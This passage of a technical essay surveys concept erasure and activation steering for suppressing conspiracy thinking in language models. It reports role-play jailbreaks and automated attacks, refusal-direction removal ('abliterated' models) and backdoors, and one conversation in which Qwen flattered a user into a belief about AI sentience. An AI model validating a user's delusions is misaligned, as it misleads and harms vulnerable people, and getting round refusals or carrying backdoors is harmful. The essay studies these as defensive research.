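Linear erasure thus means reducing the difference between two averages, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, to zero. If *v* is the difference in means, then δ lies entirely along *v*, and ablating *v* makes the averages equal.

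Ablating any other vector may leave part of the gap δ. If δ = (4, 0) and a researcher ablates (0.8, 0.6), the gap shrinks to (1.44, −1.92), which has length 2.4, or 60% of its original length. The conspiracy vector in the *Science* paper came from a Recursive Feature Machine, so ablating it would not be guaranteed to stop even a linear probe from detecting the concept.

Subtracting the same vector from every activation moves the average activation with the concept (μ₁) and the average without it (μ₀) equally, so the gap between them stays the same. Subtraction therefore doesn't erase the concept from the activations, even when it suppresses the concept well in answers. *Representation Surgery* (2024) proves that a simple shift is the best affine edit if it applies only to activations with the concept. The shift is μ₀ − μ₁, which moves their average onto the average of the activations without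 the concept. Applying it requires knowing which activations have the concept.

LEACE closes the gap for all activations at once, without needing a label for each. Among affine edits that do this, it makes the smallest average squared change. For a concept that is either present or absent, its formula reduces to

h′ = h − [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) / (δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)] δ

where μ is the average of all activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. The edit still moves activations along δ, but it calculates the distance differently. It gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

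Suppose, in the same example, that δ points along (0.8, 0.6), the overall average is (0, 0), and the two numbers are uncorrelated, with variances of 4 and 1. LEACE changes (3, 1) to about (1.15, −0.38), whereas ablation changed it to (0.6, −0.8). The average squared change over all activations is 1.92 for LEACE and 2.92 for ablation. The reading for the second concept, along (1, 0), is 1.15 after LEACE and 0.6 after ablation.

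The reading on *v* is now about 0.69 for this token, not zero, and has other values for other tokens, but its average is now the same for text with and without the concept. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that LEACE and ablation give the same result when activations are standardised, meaning that their average is zero, every direction has a variance of one, and no two directions are correlated.

The smaller edit isn't always better for steering, though. In preliminary experiments, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE gave them no better control over the model's behaviour than their simpler correction, and in many cases worse control.

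The guarantee also holds only for the data used to fit the edit. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that on new data the remaining squared gap grows roughly in proportion to *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of dimensions and *n* the number of training examples. With 200 prompts, as in the *Science* paper's conspiracy data, and activations with several thousand dimensions, a perfect result on the training prompts would be very weak evidence that the edit works on other text.

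### Four points that defeat a linear eraser

Suppose that the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the concept, while (1, −1) and (−1, 1) don't. Both groups average (0, 0). Because the averages are equal, LEACE changes nothing, and logistic regression gives every point a probability of 50%. But a nonlinear probe can still classify every point correctly by multiplying its two numbers, which gives 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent.

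The linear guarantee also applies only to convex losses, not to the share of correct answers. A straight line can still separate (1, 1) from the other three points, classifying three of the four correctly, which is better than chance.

Conspiratorial endorsement could plausibly have this structure. Let the first number be 1 when a sentence is about the conspiracy theory and −1 when it is about the official account. Let the second be 1 when the writer affirms the claim and −1 when they deny it. Affirming that the moon landings were staged is then (1, 1), and denying that astronauts walked on the Moon is (−1, −1). Both are conspiratorial, and the other two combinations aren't. Nobody has shown that models store endorsement this way, but their layers are nonlinear and could use such a pattern. A linear probe's failure to detect endorsement therefore wouldn't show that the model has lost the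 information about who believes the theory.

### Hiding a concept from every probe

To keep nonlinear probes from detecting a concept too, an edit must make the whole distribution of activations the same with and without the concept. *LEACE* conjectures that this is impossible in general without destroying useful content, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, activations could encode the concept like an encrypted message, making it impractical to find. Erasing concepts from real activations is presumably easier than that, and researchers have tried to do so with two recent methods.

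Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, match the two distributions directly. Their method, LEOPARD, keeps *r* dimensions of the activation and discards the rest. It replaces *h* with P*h*, where P = UUᵀ and the *r* columns of U are at right angles to each other and have length one. It learns U by minimising

γ ‖UᵀU − I‖² + MMD²

The first term keeps U close to the required form, and γ controls how strictly. The second is the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how far apart the two distributions are after the projection:

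MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

E is an average, *x* and *x′* are activations with the concept, and *y* and *y′* are activations without it. The function *k* measures similarity, and falls from 1 towards 0 as two activations move apart. The discrepancy is positive if activations are more similar to their own group than to the other. With the similarity function that Saillenfest and Lemberger use, the discrepancy is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

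Projecting the four points onto the first axis leaves each group with one 1 and one −1, so no probe can separate the groups. But the projection also discards the second number, which shows whether the writer affirms or denies the theory or the official account. The activation then shows only which of the two the sentence is about.

LEOPARD assumes that some linear subspace contains everything about the concept, and no single value of *r* is right in every case. In practice, its training also doesn't guarantee equal averages, so Saillenfest and Lemberger offer a version that applies a form of LEACE first.

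Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, replace the projection with a pair of small neural networks. They start from the idea that an activation X combines the concept C with everything else, which they call U:

X = f(U, C)

They assume that different combinations always give different activations, and that U and C are statistically independent. An encoder *e* turns the activation into an erased code Z = e(X). A decoder *d* then tries to rebuild the activation from Z and the concept label together. Ideally, the encoder would solve

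maximise I(X; Z), subject to Z being independent of C

where I(X; Z), the mutual information, measures how much Z reveals about X. In practice, the two networks minimise

average of ‖x − d(e(x), c)‖² + λ · HSIC(e(x), c)

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activation. HSIC measures statistical dependence and, with a suitable similarity function, is zero only when the code and the concept are independent. The weight λ sets how much erasure matters relative to accurate rebuilding.

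The decoder receives the concept label for free, so the code has no need to contain it. Anything else missing from the code would show up as an error in rebuilding the activation. The theorem makes this precise. If the decoder rebuilds every activation perfectly and Z is independent of C, then

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

where H measures information content. The code therefore contains all the information in U. As a corollary, it reveals nothing about the concept to any probe, and no other code with that property retains more of the original activation.

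The four points satisfy the theorem exactly. If all four are equally common, an activation contains two bits of information, and the concept accounts for one of them. The encoder can keep either number, because the decoder can compute the other from it and the label. It can't keep both, because together they determine the concept. In this toy model, perfectly erasing endorsement means losing either what a sentence is about or whether the writer affirms it.

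The theorem assumes that Z is independent of C, which already implies that no probe can find the concept. Its added result is that nothing else gets lost. Whether training ever meets the two conditions is an empirical question.

Simai and colleagues tested this on gender in short biographies, while trying to keep each person's profession recognisable. Before erasure, a probe identified gender with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure on BERT activations, their strongest probe, a network with five hidden layers, reached about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". Other nonlinear probes reached 54.3% to 56.8%. A separate classifier could still pick the right profession out of 28 about 74% of the time, down from roughly 80%. At a similar level of erasure, profession accuracy was 56% with the best earlier method, or 61% when that method could use profession labels.

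These results are strong, but they come from the best of five training runs. On activations from a newer model, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, accuracy at predicting gender fell only to about 63%. A direct statistical test on two sets of tweets, where the concept was the writer's dialect, found no remaining dependence in samples of 1,000. With samples of 5,000, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 cases on one set and 10 of 20 on the other. So training came close to meeting the theorem's conditions but did not meet them.

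Low probe scores can also reflect a weak probe. Simai and colleagues applied an affine method that matches both the averages and the covariances of toxic and non-toxic text, and the accuracy of toxicity probes fell from 86.8% to 71.3%. Anyone who knows an invertible edit can undo it. When the researchers did so, accuracy returned to 84.9%, which shows that the toxicity information was still present after the edit.

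Using an erased code inside a working language model is harder still. When Simai and colleagues replaced the model's final activations with rebuilt ones at every step, perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations without changing the concept caused similar damage, so most of it came from small rebuilding errors. To get readable text, they kept the original activation and added only the difference between two rebuilt versions, one with each concept label. This steers well, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover it, because the original activation is still there, along with anything about the concept that the networks failed to capture.

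### Conspiracy thinking is not independent of its subject

Simai and colleagues acknowledge that the independence of U and C is an idealisation. In a simulation, they made one part of U increasingly dependent on the concept. Even with the assumption violated, erasure kept the concept hidden throughout and preserved the unrelated parts of U almost perfectly, but it gradually removed the related part.

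The assumption is almost certainly false for conspiracy thinking. Conspiratorial text is disproportionately about governments, vaccines and secret meetings, and it is often angry or mistrustful. Toxicity has the same problem, though it seems less tied to any one subject. When Simai and colleagues sorted prompts into 20 topics, the topic alone predicted toxicity 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They conclude that this limits how far any method can erase toxicity without destroying content. The limit is probably tighter for conspiracy thinking.

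*Erasing the Wrong Thing* shows that the conflict arises even for linear erasure. Suppose that 80% of conspiratorial passages are about secret dealings, compared with 20% of other passages. A linear score that is 1 for secret dealings and 0 otherwise then averages 0.8 over the conspiratorial passages and 0.2 over the others. Linear erasure requires the two groups to have equal averages, so it has to change this score.

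We can make the averages equal by lowering the score of every conspiratorial passage by 0.6. A rant about a secret cabal then scores 0.4, while a history of Watergate still scores 1. The score is now a less reliable measure of whether a passage is about secrecy. And someone who already knows that both passages are about secrecy can tell from their scores which one is conspiratorial.

The paper proves that some such conflict is unavoidable when a concept and a subject are associated, because no edit can make the concept's averages equal both overall and within each subject while keeping a linear signal for the subject. The researchers found the same conflict in chest X-rays, where 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. After LEACE, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

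Gender in biographies is probably a milder case of it. *LEACE* measured how much a profession classifier's success rate differed between men and women in the same job. Erasing gender cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the erased activations raised it to 0.158.

For conspiracy thinking, it is better to make endorsing and debunking passages about the same subject indistinguishable to a linear probe, while keeping the subject itself detectable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* proposes a variant of LEACE that would do this by removing at most two directions instead of one. On the X-rays, the variant recovered most of the accuracy in diagnosing collapsed lungs that LEACE had removed.

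A drawback of this variant is that the concept stays partly predictable from the subject. A developer should accept that, since a model has to be able to recognize text about a conspiracy theory. The variant also needs training text labeled for both subject and endorsement, which is more work than collecting two sets of prompts.

### From one layer to the whole model

Each of these guarantees concerns activations at a particular layer. The erasers edit one activation at a time, so later layers may still be able to recover the concept by combining information from several tokens. The guarantees would carry over to later layers if the edit erased the concept from all tokens' activations jointly, because later layers can't recover information that is missing from their inputs.

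The four points show why that isn't enough. Suppose the first number belongs to one token and the second to another. Neither number alone is related to the concept, so even a perfect nonlinear eraser has nothing to remove. The next attention layer can bring the two numbers together, and the perceptron after it can compute something like their product. Simai and colleagues met a related problem in practice. Later attention to unedited tokens partly undid their edits at earlier layers, so they edited the final layer.

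*LEACE* therefore proposes concept scrubbing, which erases a concept at every layer in order. The method fits an edit for the first layer, runs the edited activations through to the second, fits a new edit there, and continues through the last layer. Fitting all the edits on the original model could fail, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive.

The paper reports scrubbing parts of speech from several language models. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this raised the average loss in predicting text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while scrubbing random directions had no measurable effect. This is good evidence that the model relies on parts of speech, and it shows how much erasing a constantly used concept can harm prediction. Conspiracy thinking is much narrower, so erasing it would presumably do less harm, but the guarantee would still cover only linear probes.

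None of this tests what the weights contain, which requires an experiment such as a relearning test. Even when an eraser works perfectly, the layers before it still compute whether each passage is conspiratorial, and the eraser removes only the result.

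## Experiments that suppress a concept in a model's answers

Researchers suppress a concept and grade the model's answers because developers can't predict what a model will write from proofs about its activations. The best-controlled experiments of this kind cover narrow topics, role-play and harmful requests, so applying their results to conspiracy theories requires some extrapolation.

### One vector for adding and removing

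Researchers usually build a concept vector and then test whether subtracting it suppresses the concept. Wu and colleagues' method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), trains each vector from the start both to promote its concept and to suppress it.

Their training data for one concept consists of 72 instructions, each with two replies from GPT-4o mini. One reply brings in the concept and the other simply answers. The training compares how likely the model finds the two replies under two different edits. With the vector added at a randomly chosen strength, the reply containing the concept should be more likely. Under one-sided ablation, which removes positive readings, the plain reply should be more likely. Two differences measure this:

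Δ⁺ = β⁺ L₊(yᶜ) − L₊(y)

Δ⁻ = β⁻ L₀(y) − L₀(yᶜ)

Here *yᶜ* is the reply with the concept and *y* is the plain one. L₊ is a reply's average log-probability per token with the vector added, and L₀ is the same quantity under ablation. The training adjusts the vector to minimise

−log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

which falls as the two differences grow. The weights β⁺ and β⁻ equal 1 unless the unedited model strongly prefers the wrong reply, in which case they rise with the size of that preference. A model answering a question about tax law rarely brings up apple trees, so β⁺ is usually large and β⁻ is usually 1.

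An older method, BiPO, also trained vectors in both directions, but it discouraged them from moving the model far from its usual behaviour. Wu and colleagues dropped that restriction because steering often aims to produce replies the model would almost never give. On the smallest model they tested, BiPO vectors scored about a quarter as high as RePS vectors at adding concepts.

Wu and colleagues tested suppression on AxBench, a benchmark for comparing ways to control a model. Its concepts are short descriptions taken from the labels of sparse-autoencoder features, such as "terms related to apple trees". They rewrote ordinary instructions to elicit the concept, then steered with a negative coefficient while the model answered. This subtracts the steering vector, although the training used one-sided ablation. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for absence of the concept,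 following the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the grades, which is 0 if any grade is 0.

One comparison used a prompt, written by GPT-4o mini, that forbids the concept. Another used vectors trained in the ordinary way, which is only to add the concept.

| Model | Layer | Forbidding prompt | Vector trained only to add | RePS vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
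| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

Prompting suppressed concepts better than RePS in every case, by about 0.2 to 0.6 points. Vectors trained to suppress a concept did no better than vectors trained only to add it on the Gemma-2 models, and only about 0.1 points better on the Gemma-3 models. This is mildly encouraging for the conspiracy vector, which researchers have also tested mainly by adding the concept.

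The comparison doesn't include the unsteered model, so we can't tell how much of the concept the subtraction removed. The harmonic mean also doesn't show why an answer scored low. An answer with grades of 2, 2 and 0.5 scores 1.0 whether the low grade is for keeping the concept or for barely making sense.

The vectors did better in a second test, which used hostile prompts to try to undo the restrictions. These restrictions were 20 simple rules that a program could check. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734 and the forbidding prompt scored 0.275. On Gemma-2-9B, the vector's advantage depended on the layer. It scored 0.952 at layer 20 but 0.518 at layer 31, compared with 0.561 for the prompt.

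AxBench's grades don't measure whether a steered model can still do arithmetic. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* for vectors that add a concept, including some trained with a version of the RePS objective. Applying such a vector to every token lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on a short arithmetic test from 93% to 4.2%, and its score on a general knowledge test from 74% to 41.3%. A prompt asking for the concept lowered them only to 88.6% and 62.1%. A vector trained to act on just four tokens of the user's prompt lowered them to 66.8% and 56.2%.

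Subtracting a vector moves each activation as far as adding it at the same strength, so suppression probably causes some loss too. The size of that loss is unknown because it may depend on whether the vector is added or subtracted.

Most AxBench concepts are subjects or kinds of wording. A model can avoid apple trees by talking about something else, but to stop endorsing the moon-landing hoax, it has to keep discussing the same subject and take a different position on it. A good AxBench score is therefore weak evidence that a vector could suppress endorsement of a conspiracy theory.

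### Keeping a model in its usual character

A conspiracy theorist is one of many characters a model can play. A developer could try to keep the model in its normal character instead of suppressing that specific one. *The Assistant Axis* tests this idea on the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to help them list 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and ghost, and write five instructions for playing each one. The models answered 240 questions under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. Many questions were about attitudes, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A judge model checked whether each answer was in character. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations over the tokens of the in-character answers to get one vector.

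The Assistant Axis is the average activation in the model's normal answers minus the average of the vectors for fully played roles. Activations score higher on this axis when the model behaves like an assistant than when it takes on another character. The axis is close to the direction along which the role vectors differ most, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. The characters a model plays therefore seem to differ mainly in how much they resemble an assistant.

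A low reading indicates trouble here, so the cap is a floor, or minimum reading. The researchers tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the readings they had collected, and the 25th gave the best balance of safety and ability. They note that the 25th percentile is close to the average reading of the model's normal answers, so the floor presumably changes many tokens in harmless conversations too. They had to apply the floor at several neighbouring layers at once, and settled on 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

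They then tested Qwen and Llama on 1,100 prompts that use role-play to obtain harmful answers. Without capping, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models. Capping cut the number of harmful answers by nearly 60%. A reduction of that size would still leave between a quarter and just over a third of the prompts working.

The limit appears to do little damage to the model's other abilities. The researchers found no overall loss across tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings slightly improved a few scores. These results are probably a little too favorable, because the researchers chose the floor and the layers by comparing many combinations on the same tests. They still contrast sharply with the arithmetic scores in Bao and colleagues' experiment, which suggests that a limit does much less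 damage than a constant push, although the models, vectors and tests all differ.

### A conversation about AI sentience

The most relevant result for conspiracy thinking comes from a single conversation, in which someone played a user who talked to Qwen about whether it was conscious and gradually came to believe they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen was cautious at first. As the user kept pushing, Qwen's reading on the Assistant Axis fell and its answers became more flattering. When the user mentioned that their family was worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." It said of a doubting relative that "she can't see what you see" and called the user a pioneer.

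The researchers replayed the user's messages with capping switched on. This time Qwen hedged its claims about consciousness and encouraged healthier behaviour. The user's later messages were responses to things the capped model had never said, so it isn't clear how a live conversation would have gone.

Of the tested interventions, this is the closest to damping conspiracy thinking. Qwen endorsed an unsupported belief, explained away other people's doubts and cast the user as a lone visionary, much like the persecuted hero in the list of conspiratorial traits. But the floor limits how far the model strays from its normal character, whatever it becomes instead, and doesn't specifically target belief in hidden plots. In Qwen, the demon role gives many more harmful answers than the angel role, although both are about equally far from the assistant.

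A model can also express a conspiracy theory in an assistant's calm, helpful voice, in which case the floor might never take effect. The models that agreed with Corso and colleagues' statements about hidden truths were not instructed to play a conspiracy theorist, so capping would probably not change most of that agreement.

*Social Priors* (2026) provides some evidence that restoring the assistant's manner doesn't restore its opinions. The researchers trained versions of a model to hold different beliefs about the users of AI, and all of the versions moved away from the assistant end of the axis. When the researchers applied the released capping settings for Qwen 3 32B, the models' average endorsement of their learned beliefs stayed at about 0.97 or higher, where 1 is complete endorsement.

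The axis may also fit some languages better than others. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the English axis with vectors for the assistant character in other languages. The average cosine similarity is 0.725 for languages with plenty of training text and 0.604 for those with little. A floor set on English conversations could therefore be less reliable in languages with little training text, so a developer should test each language separately.

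However, capping restricts a model less than a ban on role-play would. In another of the conversations, Qwen still accepted the role that the user gave it, but suggested ethical alternatives when the user asked for something harmful. A novelist would want roughly this behavior from a model, so that it could write a conspiracy theorist without behaving like one itself.

Part of the problem in the sentience conversation was sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users regardless of the facts. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) targeted sycophancy more directly, and steering reduced it in all 30 configurations tested. The most common form was deferring to claimed authority. Sycophancy rates after steering were fairly similar whatever the starting rate, so configurations that started with more sycophancy generally improved more, with a correlation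 of 0.75 between the starting rate and the reduction.

Some of that correlation is automatic, because the reduction is calculated partly from the starting rate. The narrow band is more informative. If conspiracy thinking behaves the same way, steering would help most when a prompt has given a model many conspiracy beliefs.

### Ablating harmfulness, then subtracting it

A developer might still want to target the unwanted content itself. Harmfulness is a useful comparison because, like conspiracy thinking, it covers many different subjects. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) divided it into 55 categories, including employment scams, weapons and racial hatred. They trained a linear probe for each category on the attention-layer activations of Llama 3.1 8B and used each probe's weights as one harmful direction.

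The 55 directions were nearly the same. At every layer but one, a single dominant direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined strength. The researchers ablated either all 55 directions or just the dominant one at five layers, then gave the model 100 harmful requests. A second model, Llama Guard 3, judged whether the answers were safe. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, to measure how much ablation harmed the model's other abilities. They also repeated the experiment on Qwen2 7B.

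| Directions ablated | Llama: safe answers | Llama: MMLU | Qwen: safe answers | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% | 92% | 61% |
| All 55 | 91% | 51% | 94% | 63% |
| Dominant direction | 91% | 60% | 92% | 62% |

Ablation had almost no effect. The improvement from 89 to 91 safe answers out of 100 is well within chance, since the standard error is about three percentage points. The changes in MMLU scores show no pattern. There was also little room for improvement, since both models already answered about nine requests in ten safely.

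Subtraction worked much better. The researchers subtracted the dominant direction at a fixed strength, then rescaled each activation to its original length. At high strengths, this nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama, with a minor drop in its MMLU score. It greatly reduced harmful answers from Qwen with little effect on MMLU. Steering also cut the success rate of a stronger, automated attack on Llama from 94% to 50%, but the attack succeeded every time on Qwen, with or without steering.

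Subtraction succeeded where ablation failed, and Shah and colleagues suspect this is because ablation missed part of the concept. After ablating each probe's direction, they trained new probes, which still detected the harmful categories about 87% of the time, compared with 90% before ablation. That explains ablation's weak result but not subtraction's success, because subtraction used the same dominant direction and missed the same information.

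The better explanation may be that subtraction overshoots zero and makes the model behave as though every request called for caution. It would then have added something like harmlessness, or a readiness to refuse, instead of removing harmfulness. Llama Guard would classify both results as successes. The difference matters more for conspiracy thinking, because a model that responds to every question about government secrecy as if the user were suspect would be tiresome and sometimes wrong.

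The directions were also rather crude. Each probe was trained on ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones. Averaged over Llama's layers, the combined probes correctly classified only 65% of prompts from two datasets not used in training, where guessing would get 50%. At one layer, the words that most strongly triggered the weapons probe included "terrorism", but also "Halifax" and "the".

The probes were also trained on requests, so their directions represent how the model recognises harm at least as much as how it produces harm. A model needs to recognise harm to refuse harmful requests. A conspiracy vector built from conspiratorial prompts would be ambiguous in the same way.

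A fixed steering strength poorly suits such varied requests. In *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) remove a toxicity vector at a strength they can adjust for each input. The same approach could use a strong edit for a conspiracy rant and a weak one, or none, for a history of Watergate.

### A model with built-in concept units

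All of these methods look for a concept in a model that was not designed to be easy to read. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead built concepts into their model, Steerling-8B. It has a concept module just before the final step that scores every word. Labels on the training text taught the module to use a separate vector for each of more than 33,000 named concepts. The module also has units for patterns the model discovers by itself, and a remainder that no unit explains.

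Madsen and colleagues suppress a concept with two edits. They subtract its vector from the activations at a series of layers, and they lower the final scores of words associated with the concept. The second edit needs care because plain subtraction makes some unrelated words more likely.

The last step of a language model gives each token a score, which is the dot product of the activation with a vector for that token. Subtracting *s* times a concept vector *e* therefore changes the score of a token with vector *w* by

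−s (w·e)

Subtracting a concept lowers a token's score if *w·e* is positive, meaning the token is aligned with the concept, and raises it if *w·e* is negative, because the two minus signs cancel. With tens of thousands of tokens in the vocabulary, many will point slightly away from any given concept by chance, so a negative value needn't mean that the word is the concept's opposite. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, the model favoured words such as "problem" and "breakpoints".

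Their solution is to lower only the scores of words with positive alignment:

new score = old score − s · max(0, w·e)

The following invented numbers show the difference for *s* = 2.

| Word | Alignment with publishing | Original score | After plain subtraction | After one-sided mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| report | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| breakpoints | −1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |

Both edits push "journal" to the bottom of the ranking. Plain subtraction then makes "breakpoints" the most likely word, while the mask leaves "report" on top, which was the second most likely word before the edit. The mask also makes "breakpoints" somewhat more likely, because the probabilities must add up to one, but "report" gains in the same proportion and the unaffected words keep their order.

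One-sided ablation doesn't solve this problem, despite the similar name. It subtracts only when the activation has a positive reading, but when it does, it still raises the scores of words that point away from the concept. The mask checks each word separately. In an ordinary model, the formula for the change in scores is exact only for an edit right before the scoring step, because later layers and rescaling alter the effect of earlier edits. Earlier edits could still have the same side effect, which may be one reason why strong negative steering produces odd text.

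The words most closely aligned with a conspiracy concept probably include "hoax", "cover-up" and "secret", which a model also needs to write a good rebuttal. The mask lowers the scores of these words whether the model is asserting a theory or denying it. A model can still hint at a plot using ordinary words, as in "ask yourself who benefits".

It is also hard to say how well the combined method works. The steering benchmark that Madsen and colleagues used grades how strongly a target concept appears, so it tests adding concepts rather than suppressing them. On 72 concepts, the finished base model averaged 1.25 out of 2 for showing the concept and 1.06 for quality. Before the researchers trained the model specifically to respond to steering, roughly a third of the concepts did not activate at any strength, so building a unit for a concept was evidently not enough to make it controllable.

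A named unit may not hold all of the model's information about its concept. By the researchers' measure, the concept module accounts for about 88% of the model's predictions, including the contribution of the unnamed units. Suppressing the named conspiracy unit could therefore leave information about conspiracies in the unnamed units or in whatever the module doesn't account for.

The design lowers performance moderately at most. Steerling-8B averages 51.6% on seven standard tests. Six models of similar size, all trained with at least twice as much computing power, average between 48.2% and 67.3%. These scores are for the unsteered model, so they don't measure how suppressing a concept affects performance.

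### What grading the answers can miss

Grading answers is a good test of suppression, but the results apply only to questions like those tested, and a perfect score doesn't rule out failures. Shah and colleagues' steering, at its best setting, produced 100 safe answers to 100 requests. Using the usual 95% confidence limit, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, and at that rate a chatbot would give 30,000 bad answers to a million questions about conspiracy theories.

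The judge is another source of error. In *The Assistant Axis*, the judge of harmful answers agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 examples, which is good enough to detect a 60% reduction but not to confirm a difference of two or three percentage points. In AxBench, as *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes it, the language model that writes the training examples also grades the results, so a vector may score well partly because it captures that model's version of the concept. Trained annotators often disagree about conspiracy thinking, so researchers studying it should have people grade at least a sample of the answers.

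A check for particular words is more objective but easier to pass. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to avoid a concept did avoid the forbidden words, but their answers were closer in meaning to the concept than answers to prompts that never mentioned it. The effect was small, at about 0.23 standard deviations, and the experiment used prompts rather than steering. A steered model may likewise stop writing "cover-up" but still imply that there was one.

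A vector can reduce a behaviour without representing it. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), ready-made vectors for various personas reduced sycophancy about as well as a vector built for that purpose. As a control, the researchers steered with random vectors at the same strength, and a conspiracy experiment should do this too. It should also count refusals and changes of subject separately, because a model that declines to discuss the moon landings avoids endorsing a hoax without telling the user that astronauts walked on the Moon.

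## When steering fails or the model recovers from it

Recent experiments give reasons to doubt that steering a model more strongly in the same direction produces more of the same effect. For example, if subtracting a conspiracy vector at a strength of 4 makes a model slightly less conspiratorial, doubling the strength to 8 may not increase that effect. In other experiments, a model returned to the user's question while researchers were still steering it off topic.

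### One direction, four behaviours

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model towards four different tasks, each at its own strength and without producing the other three. One task was writing answers with a negative tone. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model well for their own task, but adding both at once steered it towards an unrelated third task.

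These results contradict two ideas that Chris Olah of Anthropic used in 2024 to explain the linear representation hypothesis. One is that a vector's length shows how strongly the concept is present. The other is that concepts combine by addition, so that feedback in an informal style is represented by a "feedback" vector plus an "informal style" vector.

Neither result is mysterious, because a model's later layers are nonlinear. Many units in a network give zero until their input passes a threshold. Let *x* be an activation's reading on some vector, and suppose that the outputs of three such units combine to give

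max(0, x − 2) − 2 max(0, x − 3) + max(0, x − 4)

This total is 0 when *x* is below 2, rises to 1 at *x* = 3, and is 0 again from *x* = 4 upwards. Another set of units could peak at *x* = 7, so pushing *x* to 3 would trigger one behaviour and pushing it to 7 would trigger another. A single unit can do something similar with a sum. If *a* and *b* are the amounts added of two vectors, max(0, a + b − 1) is 0 when one amount is 1 and the other is 0, and 1 when both are 1. These numbers are invented and Hewitt's vectors may work differently, but ordinary units are enough to produce both effects.

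If a conspiracy vector behaved like this, doubling its coefficient might produce text unrelated to conspiracies. Subtracting it together with a sycophancy vector might also fail, even if subtracting either one alone worked.

The strongest objection is that Hewitt's training procedure selected for exactly this behaviour. A space with thousands of dimensions has an enormous number of directions, and it would be surprising if none of them did anything strange. Nobody trains a conspiracy vector to do four jobs at once. Hewitt anticipates the objection and sees no reason to call a difference-in-means vector more natural than a trained one, especially since trained vectors steer better. But a vector can steer well even if the model doesn't use it in its own processing.

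Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied directions that models do use, those of individual neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the activation, scaled by how active the neuron is, much like a steering vector that the model applies itself. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the token "John" whether the text is about the Gospel writer or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), reports that these neuron vectors steer about as well as trained methods do. These directions therefore look much more orderly than the ones Hewitt trained.

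Steering can also suppress an unwanted habit. The blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* described how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, by editing its weights without training. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu et al., 2026) shows that the edit amounts to steering. After confirming that the small model often got stuck in loops, Astra wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without, and built a direction from them. The edited weights push activations along that direction by an amount that depends on the current activation. Astra's invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's own answers did.

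This is better evidence than a drop in repetition alone, because a model can't solve more problems just by producing less text. But writing the same text with and without loops is much easier than writing it with and without endorsement of conspiracy theories.

Hewitt accepts that steering often works and that some directions may be linear, but thinks it is unsafe to rely on this. That seems like good advice for developers, even if the four-task vector is a contrived case. A good result at one steering strength is weak evidence about results at another, particularly one that takes readings outside their normal range. This also favours capping, which never pushes a reading below a limit that ordinary text already reaches.

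### A direction that detects a behaviour may not control it

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the refusal direction. The model-sharing site Hugging Face has more than 9,000 models with that word in their names, mostly from individual uploaders, any of whom could also have added a backdoor.

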